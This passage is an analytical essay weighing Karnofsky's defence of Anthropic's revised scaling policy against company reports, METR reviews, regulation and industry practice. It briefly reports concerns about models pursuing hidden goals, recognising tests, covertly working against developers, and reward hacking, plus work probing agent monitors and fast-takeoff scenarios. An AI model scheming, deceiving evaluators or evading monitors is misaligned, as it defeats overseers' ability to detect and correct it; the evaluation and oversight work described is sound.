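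The published documents support both Karnofsky and his critics. In his Carnegie Endowment essay on if-then commitments, Karnofsky writes that companies will delay development "if needed", and he later suggests an escape clause. But Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would look for the exception in a footnote. Anthropic did not use the exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It changed its promise before keeping it became difficult. Karnofsky would say this was the honest time to change it, but the timing also gives critics reason to expect the same thing to happen again.

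In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky had warned against trusting a company because of one pledge. That was good advice, but the people who relied on this pledge had often heard the opposite from his colleagues.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They still think a broken pause commitment would have caused more outcry than a report admitting high risk will. Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Karnofsky replies that outside review was too new to promise straight away, and that a promise to do it later would push the company to practise now.

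In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with some bold and costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Karnofsky, who also wants regulation, does not really disagree.

### What the new policy has produced

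Anthropic published one Risk Report with the new policy and a second in August 2026. In the second, *Risk Report* (2026), the company bases its argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believes.

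METR reviewed two parts of the August report, although the policy did not yet require it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also saw extensive private data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold.

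That threshold is met when AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If models normally become nine times stronger in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to become 81 times stronger. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but conceded in the private version that a factor above two "seems plausible" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

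METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is the best evidence so far that outside review adds something, because readers of the public report would otherwise have come away too reassured. METR disagreed even though it had helped invent responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and so was not a complete outsider.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This fits Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more candid when candour doesn't force it to stop. Under the old policy, meeting a similar threshold required security that he thought would take years to achieve. But the declaration appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it. A company has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors, so the new RSP may explain only part of Anthropic's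 candour.

The roadmap has a decent but short record. By 2 April Anthropic had launched its ambitious security research projects, though this was a weak test because the goal was only to launch them. It had also finished an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards, the problem behind Karnofsky's example of deleted records. A better test was the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined, which Anthropic had only moderate confidence it could do by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports success on 6 October, by Anthropic's own assessment.

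Anthropic also held models back without having promised to. In late November Amodei said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and it had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An if-then commitment would have required the same steps. They support Karnofsky's view that these policies work mostly through staff who believe in them, but if Anthropic had decided otherwise, outsiders would have had no commitment to point to.

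### From company policy to law

RSPs have had real but limited success in influencing regulation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all draw on the idea that a developer should publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its policy helped inform them, and Williams and Freund agree that such frameworks served as a foundation. The two state laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

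Both state laws require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but let them decide most of the content. A company can therefore weaken its framework and still comply by following the weaker version. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so rewriting the RSP does not by itself change those duties.

The European code goes further. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that it lets a company proceed with a model only if the company determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is a kind of risk limit, and it weakens Karnofsky's remark that regulation has not come close to requiring a pause under certain circumstances. But the company makes that judgment itself, using much the same methods as in an RSP. None of the three sets a fixed level of risk that every developer must stay below.

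Hubinger wrote in February that RSPs had become extremely unlikely to turn into the regulation their supporters had hoped for. The politics have changed since then. In September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised that a Democratic majority would make AI regulation a top priority, and his party won that majority in November. Anthropic's own lobbying has not always helped. Mowshowitz judged that a draft bill from the company, which leaked in the autumn, was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

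The federal government gained earlier access to models by another route, an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which officials could see leading models up to 30 days before release. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, without needing a company's safety policy or a law based on one. The models did not return until 1 July. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as licensing in practice.

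## Whether safer practices spread between companies

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's safety work would achieve little if nobody else took it up. He told 80,000 Hours that at least a couple of other companies would probably have models about as good, and the world would still have to deal with those. His case therefore depends on other companies adopting Anthropic's practices. Competitors have adopted most of the safety documents and some of the safeguards, but often only under pressure from governments and sometimes in a weaker form.

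### Four practices

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first RSP, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework the next May. No law required these policies, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not simply copying Anthropic, because Karnofsky and METR had been promoting the idea to the industry. Most other companies needed a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish a policy before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's list of the policies that existed two days before the Paris summit covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Laws in California and New York have since made such documents compulsory for the largest developers.

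Anthropic's implied promise to pause did not last in the same way. OpenAI also said in its 2023 framework that it would stop developing a model whose remaining risk was "critical". But in April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its policy six months earlier, and it dropped the promise altogether in February 2026.

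It is hard to say which companies copied which in publishing rules for model behaviour. Anthropic released a short list of principles for Claude in May 2023, OpenAI released its far more detailed model spec a year later, and Anthropic replaced its list with a long constitution in January 2026. Microsoft released a draft code in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. Commercial use probably explains much of why companies publish these rules, since businesses that build on a model want to know how it will behave, and publishing rules costs little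 compared with getting a model to follow them.

Classifiers that block help with weapons are better evidence for Karnofsky's case, because they cost money to run and annoy customers. Wiblin suspected that they had made Claude refuse to answer his question about surgical masks. Anthropic turned its classifiers on in May 2025. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a comparable system, in which one model flags conversations about biology and a second judges whether the answer could help with a weapon. xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in the model card it published for Grok 4 in August. OpenAI added its protections because its safety policy called for them once the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice with a weapon. In that case the policy spread first and led to the safeguard, roughly as Karnofsky and METR had hoped.

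Anthropic followed other companies on system cards. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Companies have not always published cards on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before its card, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without one. TechCrunch reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly attacked xAI's safety practices that month, and the card appeared in August. That may be a small success for pressure from competitors' staff. California now requires a transparency report by the time a new frontier model launches, so companies have less freedom to publish late or not at all.

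The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to compare companies' overall practices in its *AI Safety Index*. It gathered evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas and asked outside experts to grade each company. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose from C to C+, and Google DeepMind rose from C− to C. Meta and xAI stayed near D. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have moved closer to Anthropic while Meta and xAI did not, though the indicators and graders changed a little between editions. In both editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

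METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies would act against their developers' wishes. Its summary does not grade the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Meta's participation is encouraging, given its low grades elsewhere and its refusal to coordinate on pace.

### Whether a safety reputation wins recruits

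A race to the top depends on talented people preferring careful companies, and some signs suggest that many do. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one. About 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

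These figures do not record why people moved. Anthropic was growing fast, its shares were gaining value, and larger companies have more staff to lose. Some people did give safety as a reason. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, resigned in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Joe Carlsmith, whom Anthropic hired to help write Claude's constitution, says he feels more comfortable there than he would at some competitors because of its attitude to safety. But both men already worked on AI risk. The mechanism is much stronger if it also attracts people whose main talent is building better models, and Karnofsky says it does.

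It also needs competitors to respond, and the evidence that they do is thin. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and stopped holding departing employees to agreements not to criticise it, but it was also in the middle of a press scandal about those agreements. It disbanded Leike's team, to which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time. Karnofsky gives another reason to doubt that departures put much pressure on a company. He says a company that loses all its safety staff generally replaces them with people from capabilities work.

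### The careful company or the careless one

Taking a job at a careless company may achieve little if the company would fill it anyway. Karnofsky adds that people do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that those he knows who went where they thought they were needed more have tended to be disappointed. For these reasons, and because of the risk of reversing the race to the top, his rule of thumb is that eight or nine in ten people worried about AI safety should join the most responsible company they can find.

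Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, makes the best case that risk can be reduced at the remaining one or two companies. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company that claims to care about AI risk but does little about it, and that employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little influence, so the company must always find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures must use little computing power, perhaps 3% of the company's total, and hardly interfere with anyone else's work. Within those limits, they could monitor how the company uses its own models, collect evidence of danger, and try to train a model that people can trust with further safety research. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk, and that outsiders should prepare research for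 them to use inside the company.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's workflow unchanged, although he allowed that checking logs after the fact might come close. He also thought 3% was too high and guessed 0.3%, because ten people among a thousand researchers would be 1% of the headcount, and a company that did not value their work would give them less than their share. Other commenters expected the company to keep the ten away from sensitive projects, block them from publishing evidence of risk, or stop hiring people like them. These are good objections to the plan as Shlegeris describes it, but Shlegeris's view is close to Karnofsky's. Wiblin suggested making sure that every company has a few such people and then letting the rest work wherever they will thrive, which seems a sensible way to combine the two views.

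Carlsmith chose the careful company, Anthropic, but was not sure he was right. He joined because he thought designing Claude's character might be the best use of his skills, and because he wanted to see at first hand what he had been writing about from a distance. One doubt was that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their written rules, in which case better rules would help little. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also accepts that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them slower to criticise the company. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to that problem.

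Carlsmith also negotiated terms under which Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Other recruits could reasonably ask for the same terms. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why such terms matter. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak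 said the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, the firings do not show that it punishes dissent. But insiders who deal with outside evaluators still have to judge what they may share, and the company decides afterwards whether they judged correctly. Shlegeris's ten people would be in a weaker position than these three, because the three worked at a company that had publicly promised to give outsiders access.

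### Evaluators inside the companies

The most recent test of whether practices spread is a promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei made it for Anthropic on 12 September, and Altman made it for OpenAI the same day. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, too late to catch incidents that began earlier in development. They also saw little of the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covered every use of the model.

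Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The six-person team has company equipment and a workspace. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms.

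METR's first large result from work inside an AI company came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data. METR received free use of the models but no other payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

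Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose such redactions, and it lists what it could and could not discuss. In the four-company exercise that spring, METR had reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Evaluators will probably be able to publish less of their evidence as they look more closely at how a company improves its models.

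Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time, and some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, as METR discloses. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Gyges is right that METR lacks power, since it can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it. However, the argument overstates METR's lack of independence. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

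OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
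| Transluce | Whether internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning each assessor sees what its agreed questions require. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may also request delays. Apollo can say publicly how these limits affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that. This rule matters a good deal five weeks after the dismissals,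 because a worried employee cannot get a concern into a public report just by telling an assessor.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment. Counting from the announcements, Transluce's six weeks end in late December and Apollo's four months end in March 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme by its findings.

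Earlier, more limited access has already produced results at Anthropic and OpenAI. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported the same kind of exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, with a similar result. People who want to influence the companies without joining them can do this work, and there is funding for it. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Company employees can help by giving evaluators the data they need and fixing the problems the evaluators find.

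### The weakest link

Wiblin worried that the spread of safer practices might not matter if the least careful of the leading companies decides the outcome. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins, as the police usually do against criminals.

Karnofsky imagines a world where the three most successful companies take moderate precautions, a second group somewhat behind them takes fewer, and a few companies take none. He would expect the side with 90% of the resources to win, and probably even the side with 70%. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but he doesn't guarantee it.

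The argument depends on moderate precautions making the defenders' own AI systems trustworthy enough to use for defense. Pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt this. They think making AI safe might require a hundred measures, and that adopting half of them would barely change the odds of success. Karnofsky says he has tried and failed to understand this view. He thinks an AI system can, like a person, have some values its developers dislike without scheming to take over the world, and that such systems could still do useful work.

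His reply is weakest on biological weapons. A terrorist can try several models, so if classifiers block him on nine of ten equally capable models but the tenth helps him, they have only delayed him. Having more resources also helps defenders less against a pathogen than against a burglar. Karnofsky notes that no biological attack has yet caused a global catastrophe, but he also says that biological weapons favour the attacker more than any other danger he considers. Physical defences such as stockpiled masks would help whichever model the attacker used.

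The other hard case is a very fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that one company leaves the rest behind. Karnofsky points out that a careful company might be first, in which case a reckless one that followed would face stronger and better-resourced opponents. But if the reckless company is first, it soon has most of the resources, and the advantage he describes is on its side. He accepts this, saying that if the less responsible companies are not behind, "then we do have a problem". Faster progress makes it more important which company is first. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. If a reckless company held that lead, the careful companies' safety work would help mainly to the extent that the leader had already copied it.
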